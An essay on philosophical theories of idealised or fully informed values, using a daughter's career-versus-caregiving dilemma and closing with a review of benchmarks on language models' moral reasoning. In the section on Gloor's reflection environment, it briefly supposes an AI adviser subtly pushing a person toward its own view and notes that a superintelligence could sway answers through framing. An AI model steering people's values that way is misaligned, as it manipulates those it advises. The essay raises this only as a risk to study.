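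In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati treated the problem as one of character. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains it by contrasting two choices. Picking peach ice cream over liquorice leaves a person's tastes as they were, but deciding whether to become attentive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them also means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person, so an adviser who could appreciate both might have no character of their own on which to base a preference.

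The daughter's choice is partly like this. Ten years of caring for her father might make her patient and attached to home, while ten years in the other city might make her ambitious and rather bored by home. Either way, she would probably be glad of the life she had.

Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible rather than very hard to imagine. He also points out that her argument applies only to theories that require a person to know everything about their options. If "fully informed" means knowing all that the person is capable of knowing, she might accept the result. That weaker requirement seems sensible, and the daughter has to compare only a few possible lives. But it serves her less well when the decisive fact is one she couldn't take in, such as what it is like to have grown indifferent to the place she came from. A defender could say that in those cases neither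 life is better for her. Plenty of people already think that about some of their choices, so I don't think this refutes the theory, but it does mean that the theory gives less guidance than it seemed to.

### Does the informed self still speak for the actual one?

Rosati's other objection is that a person may not care what their informed self wants. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her informed self has to empathise with them to understand how much this hurts them. If the woman lacks empathy, she may be no more moved by what her informed self wants than someone who hates chocolate would be by the cravings of an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self. Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether real people would care.

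The two comparisons seem importantly different. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to think the obsessed self has noticed anything, but the tactless woman might concede that her informed self has noticed something about her friends. If the daughter's informed self sees that she is underestimating how lonely her father would be, she will probably want to know. She would have less reason to listen if her informed self had merely acquired a taste for expensive restaurants while sampling the other life.

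Rosati proposed a test that fits this distinction. The informed self's desires count only if they arise under conditions that the actual person, when sober and aware, would accept as authoritative. She also worried that the full-information view ties people too closely to their current motives, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. If the daughter is short-tempered with her father but wants to become patient, her informed self starts with that wish too.

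Sobel's 1994 paper raises a more disturbing possibility. A self with vastly greater knowledge and experience might see the actual person's life as most people see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Asking what the informed self would want *for* the actual person does not remove the difficulty, because the verdict would be her sincere opinion of that person's life. Defenders can exclude such a verdict by adding a condition, such as requiring the informed self to judge by the actual person's concerns, but then they need a reason for adding it.

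### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

Brandt wanted his procedure to be "value-free", so that only facts, and not praise or scolding, would influence the person's desires. Velleman objected that facts have to be presented in some form, such as words, pictures or a diagram, and that the form can change how they affect desire. The daughter could study a table of how often her father wakes at night, or she could watch a recording of him calling for her. Both could be accurate, yet they could leave her wanting different things. Requiring her to consider "all the relevant information", even "vividly", therefore does not determine a single result, since each fact could be made vivid in several ways.

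Don Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, took the criticism further. These theories appeal to people because a well-informed person seems better placed to see what is good, but they refer only to what information would *cause* a person to want. Information can change a desire without showing anything wrong with it. Footage of an operation may put a patient off surgery that they need and already understood well. If the daughter pictured the washing and lifting a hundred times a day, she might lose her wish to care for her father just because the picturing wore her down.

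Brandt anticipated something like this, saying that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeating the facts would actually diminish it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Adrian Piper answers that "would" already concerns the merely conceivable, so Brandt has drawn no distinction. This seems too quick, because it is a fact about salt that it would dissolve in water, even if nobody ever puts it in any. Brandt's reply has a different weakness, which is that a person may have had good reason to keep a desire that repeating the facts really would diminish.

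This is a bigger problem for theories that were meant to be neutral, so it damages Brandt's most. Smith openly built standards of good reasoning into his account, and requiring accurate beliefs doesn't assume that family matters more than work. Other conditions, such as calmness, are harder to defend as neutral. Requiring the informed daughter to be calm protects her from deciding in a panic. But grief at the thought of leaving may be part of how she understands what leaving would mean, so a theorist who excludes it has taken a position on the question she is trying to answer.

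### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) questioned whether people who think value depends on people's attitudes can justify improving those attitudes first. He compared this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense for someone who wants to know the time because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, repairing the watch would not make it more accurate. Similarly, if the daughter's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see why they would need correcting. If correcting them brings her closer to the right answer, that answer seems to be independent of her desires.

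This leaves subjectivists, who ground a person's good in their desires, with a dilemma. On their view, actual desires have an obvious claim to authority, but relying on them leads to absurd advice, such as to enter the doomed marriage. Idealised desires give better results but, according to Enoch, lack that claim to authority. He did not think better results were enough, since one could construct any number of theories to fit the cases. Lewis had noted that people try to imagine an option fully before trusting their desire for it. Enoch replied that they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that they are discovering values that exist independently of their desires. He allowed that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value is in a better position. Sobel observes that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in that spirit, which makes this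 a large exception.

Sobel's main answer begins with a taste test. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, testers might cleanse the person's palate between samples and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without knowing or assuming which flavour is the favourite. The precautions help the person taste what each flavour is like, and the person's response determines which is the favourite. Information about possible lives is likewise meant to show the person what each life would be like. Before the person responds, there are facts about what the options are like but none about which is better.

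Sobel argues that accuracy matters to a subjectivist because a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing. If the daughter wants the job because she thinks it is mostly research, but it is mostly administration, then in a real sense she doesn't want *that* job. He also denies that informed desires must seem alien to the person. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be odd to avoid asking just because the answer might give them new desires.

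I think this answers Enoch well when a desire rests on a mistake, but it is less helpful when someone lacks the desire altogether. A person who has never wanted pineapple has no mistaken desire to correct, so Sobel still has to explain why a desire they *would* have should count. He says that the fruit suits them. Donald Hubin offers a simpler explanation, that the person already wants pleasant tastes for their own sake and just doesn't know that pineapple has one. If that works generally, the theory could drop the informed self and rely on people's actual desires for ends, plus correct information about how to achieve them. Sobel concedes that Hubin's approach may fit the cases equally well. Hubin would also face Enoch's question of why only some desires count.

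Sobel's rationale also justifies only accuracy. It supports Lewis's demand for accurate imagination better than Smith's demand for coherence, and it gives no reason to prefer the desires of someone calm or impartial. Sobel says that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide the perfect forecast. That makes his earlier objection more pressing, and in 2009 he still counted the first-kiss problem among the serious ones. The daughter's situation also differs from the ice cream case. She might learn from a forecast exactly what living in the other city would be like, but part of her question is whether going would be a betrayal. She and her brother could disagree about that even if both had the same forecast.

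Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, considers Sobel's answer partial and offers another, drawn from David Hume and Adam Smith. People correct their reactions because acting on uncorrected ones causes practical problems. If the daughter wants to go on Monday, wants to stay after Tuesday's phone call and wants to go again by Thursday, she can't plan anything, so she has reason to discount how she feels on the worst evenings. This justifies requiring some calm in ideal reflection, which Sobel's argument does not, and it assumes no independent truth about value. But on Kauppinen's account, the best standpoint depends on the problem. An impartial spectator suits moral questions, and another standpoint may suit questions about a person's own good. The daughter would first have to decide which kind of question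 she is asking, and she may well be asking both.

### What a superintelligent adviser would change

Critics often object that nobody could know much about what a person would want if fully informed. A superintelligent adviser would weaken this objection considerably, because it might predict what the daughter would want if she could take in all its forecasts.

Such an adviser would not be the "ideal adviser" of Railton's theory, who is an improved version of the daughter and whose wants make things good for her. The machine would only predict those wants. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post about using an AI to work out what a person would want, makes this distinction, describing the philosophical theories as attempts to say what the good is and the AI procedure as an attempt to find a good approximation to it.

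Someone also has to specify the conditions of reflection under which the adviser predicts the daughter's choice. The adviser might report that she would go if she learned the facts from calm written summaries, and that she would stay if she lived through a detailed simulation of her father's evenings. Both predictions could be true. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* lists full information and vivid acquaintance as separate possible idealisations, and an adviser with greater forecasting skill could only tell her more exactly what follows from each.

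One set of conditions may be the correct one, and a superintelligence could perhaps find a convincing argument for it. But it would have to find that argument by doing philosophy, and no amount of data about the daughter's life would be enough. If Rosati is right that the daughter must accept the conditions as authoritative, the adviser would also have to find out which conditions she accepts, and she may never have thought about it.

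Sobel's argument suggests a modest reason for the prediction to matter to her now. If she would want to go once she knew everything, she is probably picturing something wrongly today, and the adviser can tell her what it is. Perhaps her father has told a friend that he dreads being the reason she stayed. She may or may not want to go once she knows this, but she will be responding to a fact about her father and will no longer have to defer to a hypothetical version of herself.

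Some of what her informed self would know can't be passed on like this, including what it is like to have lived elsewhere for ten years. For that, she would have to rely on the adviser's prediction, as a visitor relies on local people to recommend restaurants. She would also need to judge whether the predicted change would come from learning something or would just happen to her. If the adviser predicts that she would stop missing her father after two years, she might take that as a reason either to go or to stay.

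## Would reflection with a superintelligent adviser lead to one answer?

The daughter could ask what she would conclude after as much reflection as she liked, with the best possible help. If every sensible way of reflecting led her to the same conclusion, her idealised values would be definite, and an adviser could try to find them. If different ways led to different conclusions, she would need a reason to trust one over the others.

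### Gloor's thinking environment

Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last essay in a series defending moral anti-realism, divides a reflection procedure into an environment (the options a person has) and a strategy (how the person uses them). In Gloor's favourite thinking environment, the person lives somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, while the outside world stands still. A superintelligent adviser knows the main schools of philosophy and tries to help without favouring any values. Gloor doubts that it could be completely neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without already having some method.

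The adviser answers questions and sets up experiments in virtual reality. The person can run copies of their own mind, or of their younger self, and see what each copy comes to value after meeting different people or reading the same philosophers in a different order. A copy can live as someone of another gender or from a poorer family, which helps reveal biases. It can also have a sharper mind or feel new kinds of emotion. Afterwards, the copies write up what they have learned. If an insight can't be put in writing, the person can let a copy make the final decision about values. The person or the chosen copy then gives the adviser a precise specification of values, and these count as the person's idealised values.

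The daughter could have one copy take the job and live in the other city for ten years while another stays with her father until he dies. A third could grow up in her brother's position. Their reports would tell her far more than a forecast could. But she would still have to decide which copies to run, for how long, and which to believe if they disagreed.

Gloor deliberately leaves these decisions to the person. He compares his environment with a much more rigid one, in which a superintelligent adviser writes a tree of yes-or-no questions and sorts people into types by their answers, as in a personality quiz. He wouldn't want to use the rigid version because the person would understand too little to control the result, though he grants that its designers could more reliably prevent fanatical outcomes.

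Gloor also mentions two procedures that are more rigorous, both devised by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a hypothetical person answers a question with help from other people or copies of themselves, each of whom can pass on parts of it in the same way. The aim is to define an idealised judgement that people could consult about any task. Formal indirect normativity is closer to Gloor's environment, but its output must be a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome.

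Both procedures specify more exactly what happens during the reflection, but the people inside them still have to make choices. In HCH, someone has to decide how to divide the question. The daughter's question could become "What would happen to my father?" and "What do I owe him?", or it could become "Which choice would I regret?" These two approaches may well lead to different answers.

### When to make up one's mind

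People can use the same environment in very different ways. Someone with a conservative strategy starts with convictions, which Gloor describes as opinions a person protects from drift, and uses reflection to work out the rest. Someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming any convictions. The daughter might treat it as fixed that she won't let her father be neglected and reflect only on what that requires of her, or she might be willing to question that commitment too.

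Gloor thinks almost everyone would be unwise to decide everything beforehand, because they would then gain nothing from reflecting, or to never commit to anything, because they can't finish without giving the adviser a specification of their values. An open-minded reflection therefore has to become more conservative as it goes on, and Gloor argues that there is no single right time for this to happen.

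If moral realism were true, the right time would be when the person could see the correct answer. For an anti-realist, it would be when they could see what they would conclude, if there were already a definite fact about that. Gloor rejects realism and thinks there is only partly such a fact. He also points out that people have to rely on their own judgement even to design the reflection. If the daughter is competent to decide which simulated lives would teach her something, she seems competent to decide that her father must have good care. She is probably better at the second, since she has thought about parents and children all her life and has never designed a simulated life.

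One reader of the essay asked how people could safely form moral convictions while so confused about things like consciousness, especially if future technology might let them think of many new arguments. Gloor replied that a conviction is only high confidence that one won't change one's mind, and that people sometimes change their minds anyway. This helps, but a person who guards a conviction may avoid the experiments most likely to overturn it. In a footnote, Gloor accepts that human fallibility counts against forming convictions now as well as against putting too much hope in reflection.

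He does think open-minded reflection is clearly right for people who don't yet understand their options. Many intelligent and otherwise decent people in the past failed to recognise moral catastrophes around them, and people today may be making similar mistakes. But he warns against putting off every decision just because moral reasoning feels arbitrary. That feeling may never go away, even in the mansion by the lake, and people who wait for it to pass get no practice in forming their own views.

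### How the set-up could change the result

Gloor lists several judgement calls a person would have to make when planning the reflection. Years alone could make the daughter lonely or bored and so distort her conclusions. She could invite other people, but her choice of company would also influence her. If she brought her father, she would probably become more sympathetic to his side, and if she brought her future colleagues, she might start trying to impress them.

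Stopping the outside world would itself affect how people reflect. Gloor suggests that people often build their lives around a moral cause because it is urgent, and that without the urgency their reflection might feel more like writing a novel they had always meant to write. The daughter would have time to think without her father waiting for his breakfast, but she would also lose the daily demands through which she has learned what caring for him means.

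People in the environment might also have less reason to compete for status. Gloor takes this point from Wei Dai, who observed that human deliberation is closely tied to competition and to showing off qualities such as intelligence and loyalty. Without that pressure, people might think more honestly, but they might also adopt extreme values that they could never live by outside the environment.

A harder decision is whether to alter one's own mind, for example by becoming more intelligent or capable of new feelings. Gloor asks whether a person would still trust the judgement of the self they had created. L. A. Paul gave the best-known account of such changes in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can't know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Having a first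 child can be both. Her more fanciful example is becoming a vampire. Everyone who has become one may recommend it, but they are judging as vampires, and a human can't imagine a vampire's life well enough to compare it with their own.

Paul argued that people can't make such choices rationally in the usual way, by imagining how each option would feel and picking the better one. They can still choose on other grounds, including whether they want to find out who they would become. Gloor's copies can have the experience first and report back, but this may not solve the problem. The copy that spent ten years in the other city may have come to care less about her father, so her recommendation would be a little like the vampire's. If the daughter let this copy decide, she would be letting someone with different priorities control her life before she knew whether she approved of those priorities.

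The adviser's choice of words could also affect the outcome. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, describes a superintelligence asking a human whether some way of influencing people is manipulative. It can predict that the human's answer will depend on how it presents the question. The adviser could try to avoid influencing the daughter by asking her how she would like to hear about her options, but it would face the same difficulty in wording that question.

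Gloor separates these judgement calls from pitfalls, which people could avoid in theory but perhaps not in practice:

- The strangeness of the environment could cause a breakdown, or lead someone to fix their values on impulse just to get it over with.
- Copies might refuse to take part in the experiments.
- Attackers could simulate someone's reflection in order to find ways of influencing its outcome.
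- Someone who set out to study pleasure could spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget why they had come.
- An argument could persuade people by exploiting the way their minds work. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would give up all their other values for more of it, and would feel as if they had been convinced of a new morality.
- The adviser could wrongly believe that it knew the person's values better than they did, and subtly push them towards its own view.

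The sweet is an easy case because almost any outsider can see that something has gone wrong. It would be much harder to tell whether a very moving film about old age had manipulated the daughter or helped her understand her father.

### A toy model of order-dependence

Gloor also expects the order in which people encounter new considerations to affect which views they end up with. He suggests imagining someone who grows more attached to their principles each time they bring their views into reflective equilibrium. That person would resist later arguments more than earlier ones.

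A small invented model illustrates how this could happen. Let x be the strength of the daughter's conviction, where positive numbers favour going, negative numbers favour staying, and 0 means that she is undecided. An argument has a strength a, which is positive if it favours going and negative if it favours staying. Each argument changes her conviction according to this rule:

> change in x = a × (1 + x × sign(a))

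Here sign(a) is +1 if the argument supports going and −1 if it supports staying. The rule gives more weight to an argument that supports her current leaning and less to one that opposes it.

Suppose she starts at 0 and hears an argument of strength +0.4 for going. She has no leaning yet, so it has its full effect and x becomes 0.4. She then hears an equally strong argument for staying. Because she now leans the other way, it moves her by −0.4 × (1 − 0.4), or −0.24, and she ends at +0.16. If she hears the same two arguments in the reverse order, she ends at −0.16. She has the same information and reasons by the same rule in both cases, so the order of the arguments alone determines whether she leans towards going or staying.

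Making the argument for staying stronger has this effect:

| Strength of the two arguments | Final x if she hears the case for going first | Final x if she hears the case for staying first |
|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and −0.4 | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| +0.4 and −0.6 | +0.04 | −0.44 |
| +0.4 and −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.72 |

In the second row, the weaker argument wins if it comes first. In the third, the argument for staying is strong enough to win in either order, though the order still affects how convinced she is. Order therefore matters most when the arguments are closely balanced, as they probably are in the choices people find hardest.

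In this model, hearing the arguments again doesn't remove the effect of order. If she ends at +0.16 and hears the two equal arguments once more in the same order, she moves to about +0.47. If she instead considers both together before changing her mind, they cancel out, which removes the effect of order but leaves her undecided at 0.

The result depends on the rule, and nobody has shown that people's convictions follow it. If each argument always had the same effect, the order would make no difference. If arguments against the daughter's present view had more effect than arguments for it, perhaps because they were more surprising, she would end up with the view that the last argument supported. She could test this in Gloor's environment by giving two copies the same arguments in different orders. If the copies disagreed, she would know that order had affected them, but she wouldn't know which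 one to follow.

### Carlsmith's three problems

Carlsmith had already raised a more general difficulty in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He criticized the view that something is valuable for a person because they would value it after some ideal process. Several of the full-information theories take this view. Carlsmith had been inclined to accept it, but came to think that it suffers from circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

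The circularity appears when someone has to say which process is ideal. Enoch pointed out that if a process determines what is valuable, there is no independent truth about value for it to match, so Carlsmith considers three other ways to choose a process.

One way to reach a single answer would be to find a process of reflection that is best for everyone, whatever they happen to want. Reflecting with full information seems the most promising candidate, but a version of Carlsmith who knew everything would need a mind far larger than any human's. He imagines this self showing him its ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines in patterns whose appeal he can't understand. He would prefer a world of happy puppies. The larger self tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became that self, but he can't conclude from this that the change would be an improvement.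 A novel that turns its readers into egoists raises the same difficulty. It may contain no false statements, and its readers may all be glad they read it, but an altruist could still reasonably regard it as brainwashing.

Another option is to let the person reflect in whatever way they favour now. But people have conflicting wishes about how to reflect, as they do about other things. The daughter may want to think calmly but also suspect that calm makes her cold. Even if she had one clear preference, it isn't obvious why her wishes about how to think should overrule her wishes about her father. She might also be wrong about which process to trust, and this approach doesn't account for that possibility.

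The remaining way is to use the process that she would favour if she were already idealised, which is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that would win a vote under the best voting procedure. Requiring that people approve of the process afterwards doesn't help much, because a sufficiently thorough brainwashing could make its victims grateful for it.

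Indeterminacy is the possibility that several equally good processes lead to different values. One source is order-dependence, and another is that any process seems open to improvement. If ten copies of the daughter think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for longer and check the work of the first ten. She has to stop at some point, and she might have reached a different conclusion if she had stopped earlier or later.

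Passivity concerns the person's attitude to the whole exercise. Suppose the daughter believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she then gets full information. By her theory, she should now do whatever she would do in her current situation. But that depends on what she decides, so she can't find out by consulting another version of herself. Carlsmith notes that theories based on desire may avoid this puzzle, since desires can arise without a decision. The puzzle is more serious for theories based on what people would choose or believe.

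Carlsmith concludes that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". He still thinks people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value. He also thinks they can choose to give some authority to what a hypothetical self would want, but he denies that this authority exists before they grant it. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend could refuse to follow that self.

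This freedom is useful against a Voldemort, but it makes the choice harder to distinguish from a coin toss. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer. He suggests that someone who creates a value cares about the result, unlike someone who merely picks between two identical things. That seems true of the daughter, who would care deeply about her decision once she had made it. But people can also become attached to something they picked at random, so caring afterwards doesn't show that they had a good reason for choosing it.

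### Reasons to expect agreement

Moral realists are usually more hopeful about reaching a single answer. If there is a truth about what children owe their parents, good reasoning should tend to lead people towards it from different starting points. Naturalist moral realism holds that moral facts are part of the ordinary world. According to Gloor, any form of it with practical importance implies that philosophically sophisticated people would agree after ideal reflection. If Gloor is right, continued disagreement between two copies of the daughter after excellent reflection would be evidence against such forms of realism.

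The evidence would not be conclusive, because a realist can say that both copies shared a bias, or that some moral truths are beyond human minds. Agreement would not prove realism either. The copies have the same memories and much the same temperament, which might be the only reason they agree about her father. Agreement between different people would be stronger evidence but harder to get. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every member of a community reaches equilibrium, but the community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria.

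Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a reason to expect that advanced AI will eventually be better at philosophy than people are: evolution produced philosophical ability without aiming for it, whereas AI developers may aim for it directly. Such an adviser might show that one way of reflecting rests on a confusion nobody had noticed, which would reduce the number of defensible answers, perhaps to one. But Forethought also considers the objection that the answers to many such questions partly consist in facts about us. If so, a better philosopher could work out everything that follows from the daughter's attitudes, but could not discover how career and care rank if those attitudes don't settle it.

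Carlsmith makes a similar point about moral concepts. There may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to an unfamiliar case, but people may still care about having it extended in their own way. The daughter's idea of looking after someone comes from families who lived close together. It may not determine whether a daughter who is always present through a lifelike robot has looked after her father. She could reject an adviser's answer because it wasn't how she would have extended the idea, even if the adviser had made no error.

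### Living with more than one answer

Gloor calls a person's values under-defined when all the facts about that person don't determine a single set of values as theirs. Such a person may understand all the options and still find that none stands out. Or they may reach a confident conclusion each time they reflect, but small changes in how they reflect lead to different conclusions. The second case is easier to miss, because someone who reflects only once will feel that they have found their values.

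Under-defined values need not be a problem. The daughter may have no settled view about what she would owe a parent who lived for three hundred years, and she can manage well without one. Even when the gap affects a real choice, Gloor sees nothing wrong with it if she understands and accepts her situation. He objects only when people's values are under-defined because of a mistake they would want to correct. For example, someone might avoid forming any moral convictions because they believe reflection will eventually reveal the true ones, then change their approach on learning that it probably won't.

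A person could also hope for a single answer but accept some unanswered questions if there isn't one, an option Carlsmith takes seriously. His possible selves might disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and he can trust them on that. Suppose the adviser ran the daughter's reflection a hundred times, and she took the job in sixty runs and stayed in forty, but arranged good care for her father in all hundred. She would have a strong reason to arrange the care. The sixty runs would be much weaker evidence about whether to take the job, because that count depends on which versions of the reflection the adviser chose to include.

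Gloor accepts that people who have no convictions yet have nothing to lose by continuing to reflect, since they will find the right answer if there is one and otherwise all the answers are equally good. But he argues that people who already have convictions could lose something they care about. If the daughter is already convinced that she should stay, and understands the alternatives well, she could change her mind during open-ended reflection just because of the order in which she considered the arguments. Her conviction matters to her in the same way whether or not everyone else would come to share it.

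Gloor compares this to two athletes who discover that "fitness" can mean the body of a marathon runner or that of a sprinter. Neither meaning is the correct one, and an athlete who loves long distances can keep training for marathons without thinking that sprinters are making a mistake. The comparison works well for the daughter's choice between two kinds of life, but less well for the question of what she owes her father, since he has a stake in the answer and might not accept that she was free to pick whichever meaning of "duty" appealed to her.

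Subjectivists could also use the daughter's present self to choose between her ideal selves. Each ideal self is fully informed and consistent, so none has a better claim to speak for her. They could vote, but different voting rules might produce different winners, and she might feel no loyalty to a compromise that each of them supported for a different reason. Instead, she could consider them all and decide which to trust with decisions about her life, as someone might appoint a trustee. On this view, she should do what the self she would appoint wants her to do.

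The person chooses only among ideal selves who are free of her ignorance and inconsistency. This is the reply to the objection that letting her choose brings back the faults that idealising was meant to correct. She is deciding who to be, as people already do when they turn down a powerful job because they don't like what it would make of them. She also can't change trustees whenever she likes. Once she has moved to the other city and made commitments there, her possible ideal selves will take those commitments into account, and some of the earlier ones may no longer be available.

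This proposal gives a definite answer only if there is a fact about which self she would choose. She couldn't examine thousands of lives in detail, so an adviser would have to select and describe them, and her choice might depend on which it showed her first.

### Found or made?

Gloor thinks people partly discover their values and partly create them. They do find things out when they reflect. But when several ways of filling in an idea such as "doing right by my father" remain defensible, he thinks the daughter's personal history and the details of the reflection will affect which one appeals to her. At some point she has to commit to one of them or accept that the matter is open.

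She also has to decide whether the gaps are worth filling. Carlsmith has considered two reasons for anti-realists to keep working on their values. Some people like their values to be systematic. Others want to avoid a money pump, in which someone with circular preferences keeps paying to swap one option for another and ends up with the original option and less money. He found that these reasons didn't fully explain why ethics matters to him. They also give the daughter little help, because she could avoid circular preferences and have systematic values either by always putting her father first or by always putting her work first.

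A commitment doesn't always feel like a choice. Gloor observes that people who understand their options often just find that they do or don't have a strong view. If the daughter reads all her copies' reports and can't bring herself to leave, this may feel like a discovery, even if another run of the same reflection would have left her eager to go.

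## How good are present systems at moral reasoning and at reading a person's values?

The daughter can ask a current chatbot to help her reflect, though she can't consult a superintelligence. To help, the chatbot would have to notice what matters in her situation, work out what her values require there, and form a reasonably accurate picture of those values from what she tells it. Researchers have tested all three abilities, mostly with written dilemmas and often on models that companies have since replaced.

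### From a value to a duty

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMAeval, a test based on philosophical proposals for moral assistants, including Lara and Deckers's Socratic one. In this test, an assistant first derives a requirement from an abstract value, for example by working out what loyalty demands in a situation, and then applies the requirement by checking whether each possible action meets it. The daughter's difficulty is mostly with deriving. She doesn't know whether loyalty to her father means living near him or only making sure he has good care. Once she has settled that, she can easily check whether moving is compatible with loyalty.

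Galatolo and colleagues generated dilemmas and lines of reasoning with OpenAI's GPT-4o models, and people with graduate training judged the reasoning. Eighteen openly available models then rated the same reasoning and wrote some of their own, which an automatic grader marked. The overall score was:

> ½ × (average F1 for rating) + ½ × (average pass rate for writing) − 10 × (average rating error ÷ 1.5)

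The best model, Qwen 2.5-32B, had a combined score of about 62, and the worst scored about 25. Qwen's score is based on an average F1 of 52.2, an average pass rate of 83.4 and a rating error of 0.84. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

Nearly every model was worse at deriving a requirement than at applying one. The grader passed 97% of Qwen 2.5-32B's attempts at applying but only 70% at deriving. These pass rates are not very reliable, because the grader agreed with the human judges on only 75% of test cases. The models were also fairly small, and Galatolo and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

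### Weak models or strict marking?

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests the leading reasoning models of its year, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on moral dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each and 23,018 in all. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A model gets credit when an AI judge finds that it has met a positive criterion or avoided what a negative one describes.

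Chiu and colleagues graded the intermediate reasoning of 14 models. The table gives the percentage of criteria they satisfied:

| What the criteria covered | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helping the person to act | 50.1 | 27.0 | 71.1 |
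| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1 | 72.0 | 85.5 |

The averages here match the paper's scores for individual models, but its discussion gives lower averages, including 41.5% for weighing considerations. The models mostly avoided harmful advice and did worst at weighing considerations, which is where the daughter needs most help. In a separate set of 150 cases, they were better at reasoning as a Kantian or a utilitarian (about 65% each) than as an Aristotelian (58%), so someone who thinks mainly about what a good daughter would do might get weaker help.

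*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that this picture is too pessimistic. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking criteria for dilemmas, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89% of what the philosophers had listed, though its ordinary answers to the same dilemmas scored only 71%. Even Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81%. So a chatbot's advice may omit a consideration that the chatbot would have included in a list. The daughter might do better to ask what bears on her choice before she asks what to do.

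The models also listed many points that the philosophers did not, but most were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. The philosophers more often added specific consequences, including effects on careers and relationships.

Zhu and Lazar then checked the philosophers' criteria against MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. With GPT-5.4 proposing changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing them, they reworded 44% of the criteria. Many had asked for several things at once or for a point made in a particular way. Every model's score rose, and the average went from 70.9 to 89.3:

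| Model | Original criteria | Reworded criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Scoring therefore explains much of the disagreement, but the choice of text to grade also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the weakest models when Chiu and colleagues graded intermediate reasoning, but it scored highest of 13 models when Zhu and Lazar graded answers against the original criteria. For closed models like Gemini, Chiu and colleagues usually had only a generated summary of the reasoning, which may have left out much of what they were looking for.

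Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scores within a point of GPT-5.4 on the reworded test. Either small models already handle these dilemmas about as well as large ones, or a generic answer can satisfy the reworded criteria. Chiu and colleagues had experts write poor, middling and good answers to 30 dilemmas, and the original criteria distinguished them. Scoring the poor answers with the reworded criteria would help show which explanation is right.

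The experts' good answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55 in two groups that argued for opposite conclusions. These scores are hard to compare with the models' scores, because Chiu and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 100 but print a formula that runs from −1 to 1. Under that formula, 0.53 would mean satisfying about three-quarters of the criteria by weight. On either scale, good human answers scored well below the maximum, so a model that also scores below it isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

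Zhu and Lazar accept that marking criteria can't be used to check whether a recommendation follows logically from the reasons given for it. They also cite research by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The daughter's message to a chatbot would probably contain a lot of such context.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

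A model can mention every relevant consideration and still combine them badly. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They then compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies.

In one experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and general health. The 289 human participants tended to give age the most weight, but as a group they could still favour an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. When patients differed only in their number of family dependants, most people favoured the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

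Comparing single models with a crowd may exaggerate the contrast. If some people always put age first and others always put drinking first, their combined choices will look balanced even though no one weighed the two factors against each other.

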